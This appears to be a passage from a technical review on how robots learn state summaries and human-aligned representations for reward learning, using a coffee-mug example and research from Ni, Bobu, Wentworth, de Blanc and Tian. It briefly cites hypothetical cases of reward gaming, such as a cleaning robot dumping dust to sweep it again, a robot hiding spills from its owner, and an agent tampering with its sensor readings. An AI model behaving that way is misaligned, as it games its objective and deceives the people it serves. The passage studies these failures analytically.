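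The mug's state is never decodable from the steam camera's reports, because a full mug can produce any sequence of reports that an empty one can. Ten consecutive reports of "no steam" lower the belief that the mug is full to 0.0003, but not to zero. If the robot saw the pouring an hour ago, its complete history identifies the state, but a short window of recent observations does not. For the camera that reports steam equally often in both states, even the complete history of reports gives no information about the state.

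A robot can have an information state even when it can't recover the current state. If its camera runs a few steps behind, the last state it saw plus the actions it has taken since meet both conditions for an information state, though the current state is uncertain. So a robot doesn't need decodability, the ability to recover the state from recent history, to act well for a known reward. Decodability is more attractive when the reward is unknown, because any reward on states can be written as a reward on recent history if that history determines the state.

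### How a robot learns its summary

A recurrent neural network computes each new summary from the previous one, the latest action and the new observation. Its weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce some prediction error. What the summary keeps therefore depends on what the network has to predict. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) uses these prediction targets to organize a large and confusing set of methods.

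| The summary has to predict | What it must contain | Example of what it can drop |
|---|---|---|
| the best achievable return of each action | whatever changes that return | how a reward is spread over time |
| the reward and its own next value | whatever changes the reward now or later | the television |
| the reward and the next observation | whatever changes the reward or later observations | a past image with no further effect |

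Ni and colleagues prove that a recurrent summary that meets the requirements in one row also meets those in the rows above it, but not necessarily those in the rows below. They also prove that a network that predicts both the return and its own next summary needs no separate training on rewards. The reward equals the value of the present summary minus the discounted value of the next one, so the network's predictions already determine it.

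World models are networks that learn to simulate what will happen next. Many of them also train by reconstruction, in which the network has to redraw the current image from the summary. When the image shows the whole state, the summary must retain the whole state too. Under partial observability, reconstruction guarantees very little, because a network can redraw the latest image perfectly by copying it into the summary, without keeping any record of the coffee that someone poured a minute earlier. The network has to learn to keep such records by predicting later observations or summaries, which is why these models combine prediction with reconstruction.

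In self-prediction, the network produces both the prediction and the target, so it can reduce the error to zero by making every summary the same. The usual remedy is to compute the target with a frozen or slowly updated copy of the network, so that training moves the prediction towards the target, not the reverse. Ni and colleagues prove that this prevents this collapse in linear networks. In simulated walking robots, they measured how many of the summary's 50 dimensions the network used. Without the frozen copy, the number fell from 50 to a low value and the robots earned lower returns. With it, the network lost far fewer dimensions.

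They then added between 16 and 256 dimensions of random noise to what these simulated robots observed. Networks that predicted observations got worse much faster than networks that predicted their own summaries, as the table would suggest. But networks trained only to predict the return did worse still, so evidently a network doesn't learn to ignore noise just because its training gives it no reason to model it. The noise was fresh at every step, so no network could have predicted it. The experiment therefore doesn't test partly predictable distractions such as a television, which may take up even more of a network's capacity.

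The order changed on 20 small maze tasks, where the robot saw only part of each maze, received a reward only on success, and got observations without noise. Networks that predicted observations did best, self-predicting ones came second, and those trained on the return alone came last. Rare rewards give a network little to learn from, while every step supplies a new observation to predict. None of these experiments used camera images, so they are indirect evidence about a robot in a kitchen.

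### A summary suffices only for some rewards

A self-predicting summary can omit the contents of the mug for the same reason it can omit the television. The first condition for an information state depends on the reward, so a summary can be sufficient for one reward and useless for another.

Suppose the robot learned its summary from deliveries that somebody scored for speed, giving 10 for carrying the mug fast and 4 for carrying it upright, whether it was full or empty. The person who doesn't mind spills has these same rewards. The mug's contents don't affect the reward for any action, or anything else that earns a reward, so a summary that merges full and empty predicts both the reward and its own next value perfectly. It even satisfies bisimulation, the strictest rule for merging states.

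The robot then works for someone who does mind spills, and tries to learn their reward as a function r(z, a) of its summary z and its action a. If a history h₁ with a full mug and a history h₂ with an empty one give the same summary, then r(φ_R(h₁), a) = r(φ_R(h₂), a) for every function r. But the correct reward for carrying the mug fast is −20 after h₁ and 10 after h₂. No function of z can give both values, so the robot cannot learn that anyone wants it not to spill.

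Feedback doesn't fix this. Suppose the robot watches the person carry thousands of mugs, half of them full, and the person always knows which are full. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 0.1, the person carries a full mug fast with probability 0.08 and an empty one with probability 0.65, or 0.36 overall. The robot fits a single value for carrying fast to that 0.36 and, with the value of carrying upright fixed at 4, gets −1.6. More demonstrations would only make this estimate more precise. The robot then carries every mug upright and earns 4, while a robot that could tell the mugs apart would earn 7 on average. Its gripper may have measured the weight of each mug, but the representation discarded the reading before the reward model could use it.

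The robot does not notice that its summary is missing something, so it has no reason to go back to its stored recordings and learn a better one. As the robot sees it, the person carries the same kind of mug fast on some days and upright on others. A Boltzmann-rational person with a mild preference would behave the same way, so the robot attributes the variation to human error when it should have taken it as a sign of missing information.

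The robot needs to know the reward to decide which differences its summary of past observations may drop, but it has to use that summary to learn the reward. It therefore has to choose what to keep before it knows what the person wants.

### Can the robot keep everything?

A summary of past observations that suffices for every reward on states must contain the entire belief. Suppose the reward is 1 in some state s and 0 in all others. Its expected value is b(s), the belief in that state, so a summary that predicts this reward must determine b(s). The same is true for every other state. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe a kitchen, the belief is a distribution over about a million states, and the robot again needs the list of states and the model that it lacked.

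The robot could keep the raw history instead, which needs no model. But 20 looks at the mug can produce about a million different sequences of reports, whereas the tally has only 21 possible values. A robot that treated every sequence as a separate case would need feedback on each. Neural networks generalise between similar cases, so they would need less feedback than that, but still more than with the tally. Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) write in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* that abstraction can reduce the experience an agent needs, but inherently discards information that the best policies may depend on.

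The experiments by Ni and colleagues suggest that whether a robot should predict every observation depends on its surroundings. This strategy worked best in clean mazes and poorly amid noise, and homes are closer to the noisy case. The robot also can't safely add a few extra details to a compact summary. Once the summary includes the television picture, the second condition requires it to predict the next picture too, along with whatever the programme depends on.

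The best argument for a rich summary is that the robot's own sensors easily supply a lot of data. Data from the person are harder to get. Each detail added to the summary is one more thing the person might care about, and the robot needs comparisons or demonstrations to rule it out. With 20 yes-or-no details and a reward that simply adds up their effects, the robot has 20 weights to learn. If the details can interact, as the contents of the mug interact with its speed, it may have up to about a million values to learn, and few owners will answer that many questions.

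A compromise is to keep the features needed for a range of plausible rewards. Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm that solves a sample of earlier tasks and keeps every feature that mattered in at least one. With enough earlier tasks and any of the first four rules for merging states, the retained features allow an optimal policy in a new task from the same source. In their example, each state had two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The rule φ_Q* kept the coordinates and the colour, while φ_a* kept only the coordinates. φ_π* kept a single coordinate, which was not enough to plan well.

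The guarantee depends on the sample of earlier tasks. Walsh and colleagues warn that the features may be insufficient if those tasks are few or the new one is rare. If none of a robot's previous owners minded spills, the mug's contents never affected the reward, so the algorithm drops them from the representation. The first owner who does mind would have to teach the robot a new feature before teaching it the reward.

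## What if the person and the robot represent the same scene differently?

A robot that has to choose what information to keep before it knows the reward could follow the person, who has already made that choice. Someone carrying a mug of coffee ignores the pattern on the carpet and roughly tracks how full the mug is and how far it tilts. Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot should aim for the same representation and learn it explicitly before learning any task.

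### Two summaries of the same events

In Bobu and colleagues' model, the robot and the person go through the same sequence of states s. The robot summarises its history h_R as φ_R(h_R), and the person summarises their history h_H as φ_H(h_H). The model assumes, based on psychology, that people don't estimate the whole state. For example, to decide whether two unfamiliar objects have the same shape, someone looks around both and builds a rough three-dimensional model of each, ignoring anything irrelevant to shape.

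The model has two rewards for the same person. The first, r*, scores states by what the person really wants. The person can't see the state, so they judge by the second, r_H, which scores φ_H(h_H) and approximates r*. If the person believes that a full mug is empty, r_H gives 10 for carrying it fast, while r* gives −20.

### Where the usual methods assume a match

In imitation learning, the robot copies the person's actions without inferring their purpose. The person chose those actions based on φ_H(h_H), but the robot has to reproduce them from φ_R(h_R). This works only if the robot can determine φ_H(h_H) from φ_R(h_R).

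Suppose again that the robot's summary omits the contents of the mug, and that the robot copies an owner who minds spills. It learns to carry any mug fast with probability 0.36, the owner's overall rate. The owner earns about 4.9 per mug on average, while the robot earns about 0.7 with the same overall mix of actions.

Reward learning makes the same assumption at a different point, when the robot interprets each piece of feedback as if the person had judged by the robot's summaries. When those summaries omit the mugs' contents, the robot carries every mug upright and earns 4, as in the earlier example. That beats imitation here because the robot at least picks the best action for the flawed reward it learned.

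### Four requirements and one score

Bobu and colleagues list four requirements for the robot's representation:

1. It captures everything relevant to the task. A cleaning robot that represents only the amount of dust it collects may dump the dust out to sweep it up again.
2. It leaves out what is irrelevant, so that the robot can't mistake a coincidence for a cause.
3. The person can teach it with little time and effort.
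4. People can understand it.

They combine the first three into a measure of representation alignment, meaning how simply and completely the person's representation can be computed from the robot's:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(h_R) − φ_H(h_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

Here the matrix F estimates each of the person's numbers as a weighted sum of the robot's numbers. The first term adds up the squared errors of these estimates over all state sequences, using the best possible F. The second subtracts a penalty λ for each number in the robot's summary. Higher scores are better, and every score is below zero.

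The restriction to weighted sums represents the third requirement. If the robot could ask the person for the values of φ_H(h_H) in some situations, it could fit any function to the answers, but a complicated function might need a great many of them. Bobu and colleagues cite evidence that a linear map is a good stand-in for a simple one. The fourth requirement has no separate term. They argue that meeting it takes almost no extra work, because a robot that can translate its summary can show the person examples labelled with the translation.

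### Scoring the mug

Suppose the mug's fullness and tilt can each be 0 or 1, giving four equally weighted states. The person represents both features, so φ_H = (fullness, tilt). Let λ be 0.1, and let F have no intercept, so it can't add a constant to its estimates.

| The robot's summary | Recovery error | Size penalty | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| tilt | 1.5 | 0.1 | −1.6 |
| fullness, tilt | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
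| fullness, tilt, colour | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| fullness XOR tilt, tilt | 1.33 | 0.2 | −1.53 |

With tilt alone, F copies the tilt exactly but has to estimate fullness as a multiple of tilt. For an upright mug, this estimate is always 0, which gives an error of 1 when the mug is full. For a tilted mug, the best estimate is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 whether the mug is full or empty, so the total error is 1.5.

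The last summary pairs tilt with "fullness XOR tilt", which is 1 when exactly one of fullness and tilt is 1. Together, the two numbers determine fullness, which equals the XOR in an upright mug and is its opposite in a tilted one. The summary therefore holds all the information in φ_H, yet it scores barely better than tilt alone, because F is a weighted sum and can't switch between the two rules. The best F gives each number a weight of 1/3 and is off by 2/3 in three of the four states. If the robot adds the product of the two numbers as a third, F can recover fullness as XOR + tilt − 2 × product. This raises the score to −0.3, even though the product adds no new information.

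Suppose the robot's sensors register the mug's tilt but not its fullness. Any φ_R then gives the same output for a full mug and an empty one at the same tilt. The best estimate of fullness is 0.5 in every state, so the total error is at least 4 × 0.25 = 1, even if F could be any function. The highest possible score is −1.2, which the robot can reach with a summary that contains the tilt and a constant that F can use to produce the 0.5. One look through the steam camera would reduce the minimum error to about 0.73 on average. Better training can fix the XOR summary, but this robot needs another sensor or a person to tell it what is in the mug.

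### Raw observations, features, embeddings and graphs

Nobody can search every possible φ_R, so designers first choose a type of representation. Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and sorted the representations in them into four types.

| Type | What the robot might keep about the mug | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | every camera image and gripper reading | discards nothing | huge, and hard to interpret |
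| Feature set | fullness, tilt, distance to the laptop | few numbers, each with a meaning | somebody has to think of every feature |
| Embedding | 50 numbers from inside a neural network | small, and learned from data | the numbers may not match anyone's concepts |
| Graph | "coffee in mug", "mug above carpet" | shows how things relate | laborious to build, and easily incomplete |

ψ penalises size because learning from a large representation, such as raw observations, can take a lot of data. A single colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, so at λ = 0.1 its size penalty is about 92,000. Systems that learn directly from images can need thousands of demonstrations for each task, and they may still fail in a kitchen that looks different from the ones they trained in.

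A feature set has the opposite trade-off. The robot has little left to learn if the set includes fullness and tilt, but feedback can't add fullness if the designer forgot it. Graphs carry the same risk and also grow faster, because the number of possible links rises with the square of the number of objects, from 45 pairs for ten objects to 4,950 for a hundred.

Bobu and colleagues doubt that an embedding trained only by reconstruction or prediction, without human labels, will capture the person's concepts. They write that any match between the resulting numbers and human concepts is mostly a coincidence. People can supervise the embedding directly, which makes a match more likely but takes up their time. Across all four types, wrong structure can be worse than none, and better structure improves alignment but takes more human effort.

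### What the score leaves out

ψ is difficult to compute because people can't state φ_H, the function by which they summarise a scene such as a kitchen. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to solve their optimisation problem. When they compute ψ for existing methods, they use tasks where the experimenters had specified φ_H themselves.

The robot has to rely on indirect signs of a mismatch, such as behaviour it can't explain. Bobu and Peng, in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, describe a case without such signs, which they call feature confusion, where the person responds to something the robot doesn't represent but the robot's representation can still explain the response. Suppose that in one household the white mugs have always been full and the blue ones empty. A robot that represents colour but not fullness can predict perfectly how the owner will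 carry each mug, until somebody pours coffee into a blue one. The sum in ψ covers all state sequences, including the one in which the blue mug is filled, so the robot's true score is poor, even though colour appears to be a perfect substitute for fullness in the data it has.

Even when φ_H is known, the score depends on choices that have nothing to do with the person. If φ_H records the coffee in litres and a full mug holds 0.2, every squared error in fullness shrinks by a factor of 25. Tilt alone then scores −0.16 and beats the complete summary at −0.2, so the "best" robot ignores the coffee. The units of the robot's own numbers don't matter, because F can rescale them. In the original units, allowing F an intercept raises tilt alone to −1.1 and the XOR pair only to −1.2, which reverses their order. These objections aren't fatal, because a designer could weight each part of φ_H by how much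 it affects the person's reward, but that requires knowing the reward, which the representation was meant to help the robot learn.

A more serious objection is that φ_H may itself be a bad summary, and the formula rewards the robot for copying it anyway. The person across the room can't see into the mug and assumes that every mug is full, so their φ_H contains a constant and the tilt. A robot that copies this φ_H scores −0.2. If it adds its gripper's accurate reading of the contents, its score falls to −0.3, just as it would if it added the colour. The formula rewards capturing only what the person represents, so it meets the first requirement, which covers everything relevant to the person's true objective, only when the person has missed nothing. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with several people could align with the group's combined representations, which would leave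 only the blind spots that everyone shares.

To understand a person's actions, the robot needs to know about the person's blind spots. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) starts from the finding that people plan with simplified versions of a task to save mental effort. In its hardest test case, the person doesn't understand one feature of the task, and a robot that infers only the reward assigns high probability to a badly wrong one. If the robot also infers which simplification the person is using, it gets the reward right. Similarly, the robot should use φ_H, the person's representation, to work out why the person across the room pressed the stop button, but use its own gripper reading to decide how to carry the mug.

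This division of labour seems right, and Bobu and colleagues allow for it when they discuss robots that teach people what they have missed. But it means the robot applies the person's reward, r_H, to facts outside the person's representation, where r_H isn't defined.

### Is the reward about the world or the person's picture of it?

Suppose the robot carries a full mug too fast and spills coffee behind the sofa, where the owner never looks. The owner's summary is the same as if the carpet were dry, so r_H scores the delivery at 10, while r* scores it at −20. A robot that had learned φ_H and r_H perfectly would have no reason to avoid the spill. r* therefore seems the better objective, but it is a function of the complete state, down to the atoms, and the owner has no preferences at that level of detail.

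John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) addresses this tension. Wentworth models a person as an ideal reasoner who maximises expected utility using a causal model of the world. Most variables in that model are latent, meaning the person infers them and never observes them directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent, since the eyes detect only light. The person's utility depends on the actual values of these variables, not on the person's estimates of them.

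Wentworth's main example is an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If the pictures of some worlds do show mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides to go unreported. The AI has learned what affects the person's estimate of their utility, like the robot that learns to spill behind the sofa.

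Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this, because people can't predict everything an action will cause. Some actions don't fit their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit the model of anyone living a thousand years ago. Watching what people do can also miss what they value, since no choice reveals how much someone cares about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect.

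Wentworth's pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. This is harder still when a latent variable refers to nothing. Some people care whether ghosts are happy, for example, and it isn't clear what a helpful AI should do about this if there are no ghosts. If the AI adopts the person's model, it inherits the model's mistakes, but if it uses a better model, the person's values may not be defined in it.

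Ghosts are a marginal case when little depends on them, because somebody who stops believing in them loses one concern and keeps the rest. But somebody who thinks of honesty and family duty as owed to the ghosts of their ancestors would have to rebuild a good part of their morality if they stopped believing, and they might not trust their first attempt.

The mug is one of the easier cases. "Full" refers to the amount of coffee, and the owner would readily agree that a gripper measures that better than a glance from the sofa. So by the owner's own standards, the robot's estimate should match the actual amount of coffee, even when the owner's estimate differs. However, ψ measures agreement with the owner's estimate.

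### Moving a reward to a new model

A simpler version of the problem arises inside a single agent. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that has a utility function defined on the states of one model of the world, its ontology, and then discovers a better model. Suppose its goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, which would leave its goal without a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

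The agent could avoid the crisis if its goal were defined only over its own sensor readings, which mean the same thing in any model. De Blanc rejects this because designers want the agent to change the world, and an agent with such a goal may tamper with the readings instead.

He proposes translating the states instead. If U is the utility function on the old states, the agent looks for a map m from new states to old ones and gives each new state x the utility U(m(x)). If the map is probabilistic, the agent averages the utilities of the old states x could map to, weighted by their probabilities. To choose m, the agent also looks for a map from old states to new ones, and adjusts both maps until each model can simulate the other as closely as possible, both in how actions change the state and in the sensor readings.

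His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matches the two ends with the old ends, and divides the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

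De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones. It also chooses the map without considering what the goal was for. Suppose the robot's old model had only full and empty mugs, and it discovers half-full ones, which show steam on 35% of looks. That is midway between the 60% for full mugs and the 10% for empty ones, so if only the sensor readings had to match, the robot would treat a half-full mug as an even mixture of full and empty. Carrying it fast would be worth 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 10 = −5. If coffee at that level never reaches the rim, the correct value is 10, but the robot cannot learn this by comparing steam readings.

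Bobu and colleagues' matrix F serves the same purpose as m, since it translates the robot's summary into the terms used to define the person's reward. But de Blanc's agent starts with both models and the utility function, while a household robot has only its own model.

### When is a translation sure to exist?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that another agent's concepts determine its own, without knowing what the other's concepts are. They assume that the two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

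1. Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
2. Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂.

If Λ is natural, it is a function of any latent variable with which the other agent fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. This is because Λ is information that X₁ and X₂ share, and a full explanation of their connection has to contain everything they share. The converse also holds. The other agent could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent variable, so Λ is a function of every latent variable the agent might choose only if X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ.

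The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately, as they do for the mug. Let X₁ and X₂ be two batches of ten looks through the steam camera, which are independent given the contents. Each batch leaves an average of 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the contents, compared with 1 bit before any looks. By the theorem, if another agent has a latent variable that explains why the two batches tend to agree, that variable leaves at most twice as much uncertainty about the contents, or 0.24 bits. A robot that explains the agreement without a notion of "full" must therefore have something nearly equivalent. With only one look in each batch, the bound is 1.57 bits, which guarantees nothing because the uncertainty was only 1 bit to begin with.

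*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls natural latents "a first answer" to whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours can't express. The theorem shows that a translation exists, but the two agents still have to find it. The theorem applies only where they make the same predictions. An owner who has just poured the coffee expects steam on 60% of looks, while a robot that missed the pouring expects it on 35%, so the theorem doesn't cover them until one tells the other what it knows.

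## How can a robot learn the person's representation, and how well does it work?

An owner can't write down φ_H for the robot, but researchers have built methods that let the owner teach it by pushing the robot's arm, guiding the robot through a movement, or saying which of several videos they prefer. Before the robot can ask for this teaching, it has to detect that its representation is missing something.

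### Noticing that a feature is missing

Suppose a robot's reward depends only on the mug's height above the table, and a person twists the robot's wrist to keep the mug upright. The twist also raises or lowers the mug slightly, so if the robot assumes every correction is about features in its reward, it will infer that the person cares about height.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot first checks whether any reward on its features would explain the correction. It does this by inferring the weights on its features together with β, the constant in the Boltzmann model, which most methods fix in advance. The estimate of β is high if some set of weights explains what the person did, and low if the person's behaviour looks random under every set of weights. The weights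 have to keep a fixed overall size, because doubling them all and halving β would give the same predictions.

The full calculation is too slow for a robot that must react while someone is pushing it. For corrections, the robot therefore compares the push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed its features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much the person minds the effort. Suppose k = 2, λ = 1 and height is the only feature. A push of 3 downwards and 1 sideways gives β̂ = 2 / (2 × (10 − 9)) = 1. A push of 1 downwards and 3 sideways is just as strong but gives β̂ = 2 / (2 × (10 − 1)) = 0.11, because most of the effort did not change the height. The robot uses labelled pushes from earlier participants to turn β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push. The lower this probability, the less the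 robot learns from the push.

Twelve people, ten of them with a technical background, tried this on a seven-joint JACO arm carrying a cup. The baseline was the same learning method with β fixed. When people corrected a feature that the robot lacked, the new method ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well. In the survey, the methods differed significantly on questions about unwanted learning (p = 0.0046), but not on questions about whether the robot had done the task or understood it. This is expected, because a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning something false but still doesn't hold the cup upright.

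A separate test with demonstrations shows where detection fails. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from the person's body. From one starting position, no reward explained the demonstrations, and the robot's confidence was correctly low. From another, some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot became confident that the person was trying to keep the cup away from it.

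Ordinary human noise can also hide a missing feature, as it did for the robot whose summary omits the contents of the mug. Suppose the robot considers two rewards, one in which carrying fast earns 6 more than carrying upright and one in which it earns 6 less. The owner with β = 0.1 carries 36% of the mugs fast, which fits the second reward with β = 0.093, almost the real value. An owner with β = 1 would carry almost every full mug upright and almost every empty one fast. If half the mugs are full, the split is about even, which fits neither reward unless β is below 0.001, so the robot could tell that something was wrong.

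### Teaching one feature at a time

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot that finds it is missing a feature asks the person about that feature alone, instead of asking for complete demonstrations of the task and learning a new reward from them. The person gives feature traces, movements along which the feature steadily declines. To teach closeness to a laptop, they place the robot's hand above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights.

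A neural network φ learns to give each state a value between 0 and 1. For two states s and s′ on the same trace, with s earlier, training raises the probability

P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training also pushes the starting states of all the traces towards one shared value, and the final states towards another. Ten traces of 39 states each, the average length in the experiments, contain 7,410 ordered pairs, and the starts and ends add another 90, so a few movements provide a lot of data. The robot then adds the new feature to its reward with a weight of zero, and uses the correction it couldn't explain to set the weight.

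The baseline was a neural network that learned the reward directly from demonstrations and also took the robot's known features as inputs. An expert supplied equal numbers of traces and demonstrations on a real JACO arm, although the demonstrations were longer, averaging 61 states. In three tasks with one missing feature each, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward than the baseline's at every amount of data.

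Twelve other people then taught three features with ten traces each. They all had a technical background and worked in a simulator because of the pandemic. Their features were far better than untrained networks, and the difference from an expert's features was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), though with twelve people a real difference could easily go unnoticed. Rewards built on these features also beat the baseline, even though the baseline used an expert's demonstrations from the real arm.

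The study does not test the hardest part of the person's job, which is working out what bothered them and how to make it decline steadily. The experimenters told people which feature to teach and showed them what it looked like, but an owner who has just grabbed the robot's arm would not have this help. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. An expert also supplied the corrections that set the weights.

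The robot's input consisted of the positions of its joints and of the objects, plus the orientation of its hand. Networks that received both positions and orientation learned coincidental correlations between them, so the team trained each feature on only one or the other. Someone therefore had to know in advance that "upright" depends on orientation, which is part of what the robot was supposed to learn.

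*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn from demonstrations. The person first teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates how to combine them.

### Asking what looks alike

Feature traces require the person to think of one feature at a time. Similarity queries avoid this. In similarity-based implicit representation learning (SIRL, 2023), the person sees three trajectories and picks the two most alike. A network learns to turn each trajectory into a short list of numbers, so that the chosen pair are close together and the third is further away. If an owner keeps pairing deliveries in which the mug stayed upright, whatever the route, the numbers have to reflect the mug's tilt.

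In their 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues compare an embedding trained on human answers with raw observations and with an embedding trained by reconstruction, without human input. In arm tasks where the true representation had four features, the embedding trained on human answers was the best aligned, but it was poorly aligned when it had too few answers. The reconstruction embedding was equal to or slightly worse than raw observations. It did better in a simpler grid world, where the network could separate the relevant factors more easily.

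Asking a person which robot behaviors are alike can reveal differences that asking which is better would miss. An owner who doesn't mind spills may rate a delivery that spills and one that doesn't as equally good, but can still say that they look different. Those answers could help the robot with a later owner who does mind spills. The drawback is that the representation may also include differences that nobody cares about.

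### Training a camera's representation on preferences

The networks that learned from feature traces received the positions of joints and objects, which the robot had already extracted from its sensors. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from camera images instead. Its method, RAPL, takes a vision network pretrained on a large image collection and adjusts the last layer, which turns each image into 32 numbers.

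The person ranks three videos of the robot from best to worst. The adjusted network should make the best video closer to the second than to the third. If the two distances are d₁ and d₂, the model gives the person's ranking a probability of

exp(−d₁) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂))

and training raises this probability across all the rankings. With distances of 1 and 3, for example, it is 0.88.

The method measures the distance between two videos by optimal transport, which matches the frames of one to the frames of the other so that the total difference between the matched frames' numbers is as small as possible. The same matching also supplies the reward, which is higher when the robot's frames closely match those of a video of good behaviour. The method therefore uses all the human rankings to learn the representation rather than to train a separate reward network.

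In a simulated task, a Franka arm had to push two objects to a goal together, not one at a time. RAPL learned from 150 sets of videos ranked by a simulated person with a known reward. With RAPL, the arm succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as with the true reward. The main baseline, which learned a reward directly from images using the same rankings, succeeded at most about 10% of the time. It improved with twice as many rankings but was still well behind RAPL. It did poorly partly because it gave weight to the background and to the robot's own arm.

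The comparison slightly favours RAPL, which also had ten videos of expert behaviour to match. The videos can't explain the whole gap, because other baselines matched the same kind of videos using off-the-shelf representations and also stayed near 10%. The simulated arm's task was easier than a real arm's would be, because it chose its actions from the true state and used images only to calculate its reward.

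*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested RAPL on a real Franka arm with real human rankings. The arm had already learned three tasks from 100 demonstrations each, but often did them in ways the user disliked, such as putting its gripper inside a cup of water. The user ranked 20 sets of videos per task. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings, used it to generate 200 artificial ones, and retrained the arm on those. The user then judged the arm's behaviour in 15 arrangements of each task, and the scores are the proportion that was acceptable.

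| Source of the rankings used for retraining | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Bag of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original behaviour) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Human labels only | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Reward learned directly from images | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reward learned directly from images | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| R3M, an existing vision network | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

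RAPL and the 100 human labels both average 0.67 over the three tasks, but RAPL uses a fifth as many rankings. Each score comes from 15 trials, so a difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials, too few to tell whether RAPL is better than human labels on the cup or worse on the fork. The paper doesn't report how many people did the ranking and judging. But the gap between RAPL and the direct method with the same 20 rankings is large in all three tasks.

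R3M's results help show whether language can replace the user's input. R3M was trained on first-person videos, partly by matching them to language, but not on this user's rankings. It averaged 0.17, below the arm's original behaviour at 0.27. It evidently didn't learn from language about what people are doing that this user wants the gripper kept out of the water. R3M dates from 2022, and a newer model given the user's own explanation might do much better.

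### Is the extra effort worth it?

Few studies have measured alignment itself. In one that Bobu and colleagues collected, Tucker and colleagues found that an embedding trained on both human task data and automatic prediction tasks was up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. In another comparison, features that a person had taught one at a time had a third of the alignment error of raw observations.

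That second advantage depends on good teaching. According to the review's main text, noisy features lead to as much error as raw observations, but according to its replotting of the data, the gap only narrows. Both accounts seem to conflict with the study in which twelve people's imperfect features still beat the baseline. The number of learned features may explain the conflict. The robot in that study learned one feature and already had accurate versions of the others, while the review's comparison includes robots that learned up to three, and the errors of several noisy features can add up.

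The methods also differ in how the teaching effort grows. At ten traces per feature, a kitchen with 20 relevant details would take 200 traces, though the owner can put off teaching a detail until it causes trouble. The number of preference rankings doesn't grow as obviously with the number of features, but Tian and colleagues collected new rankings for each task. They report that 200 rankings for one task take about a day, so 20 should take about a tenth of that. The arm also needed 100 demonstrations beforehand.

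In the simulated pushing task, RAPL succeeded about 45% of the time with 25 rankings, 58% with 50, 65% with 100 and 70% with 150, so each additional ranking helped less as the total grew. A success rate of about 70% may be good enough for a cup of water, but an owner might reasonably want a higher rate before trusting the robot with boiling coffee.

On this evidence, limited human input is better used to learn the representation than to learn the reward or the behaviour directly. Feature traces worked better than an equal number of demonstrations, and RAPL worked better than learning the reward directly from the same rankings. But each team tested its own method, mostly with simulated people or small groups of young people with technical training. No participant lived with the robot or had to find out unaided what it had failed to learn.

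### What the sensors never register

All these methods select and combine data from the robot's sensors. The detection study assumes that the robot knows where every object and person is, and the networks trained on feature traces receive object positions as input. If the robot's cameras had missed the laptop, the robot could not have learned to keep away from it, however many traces it was given.

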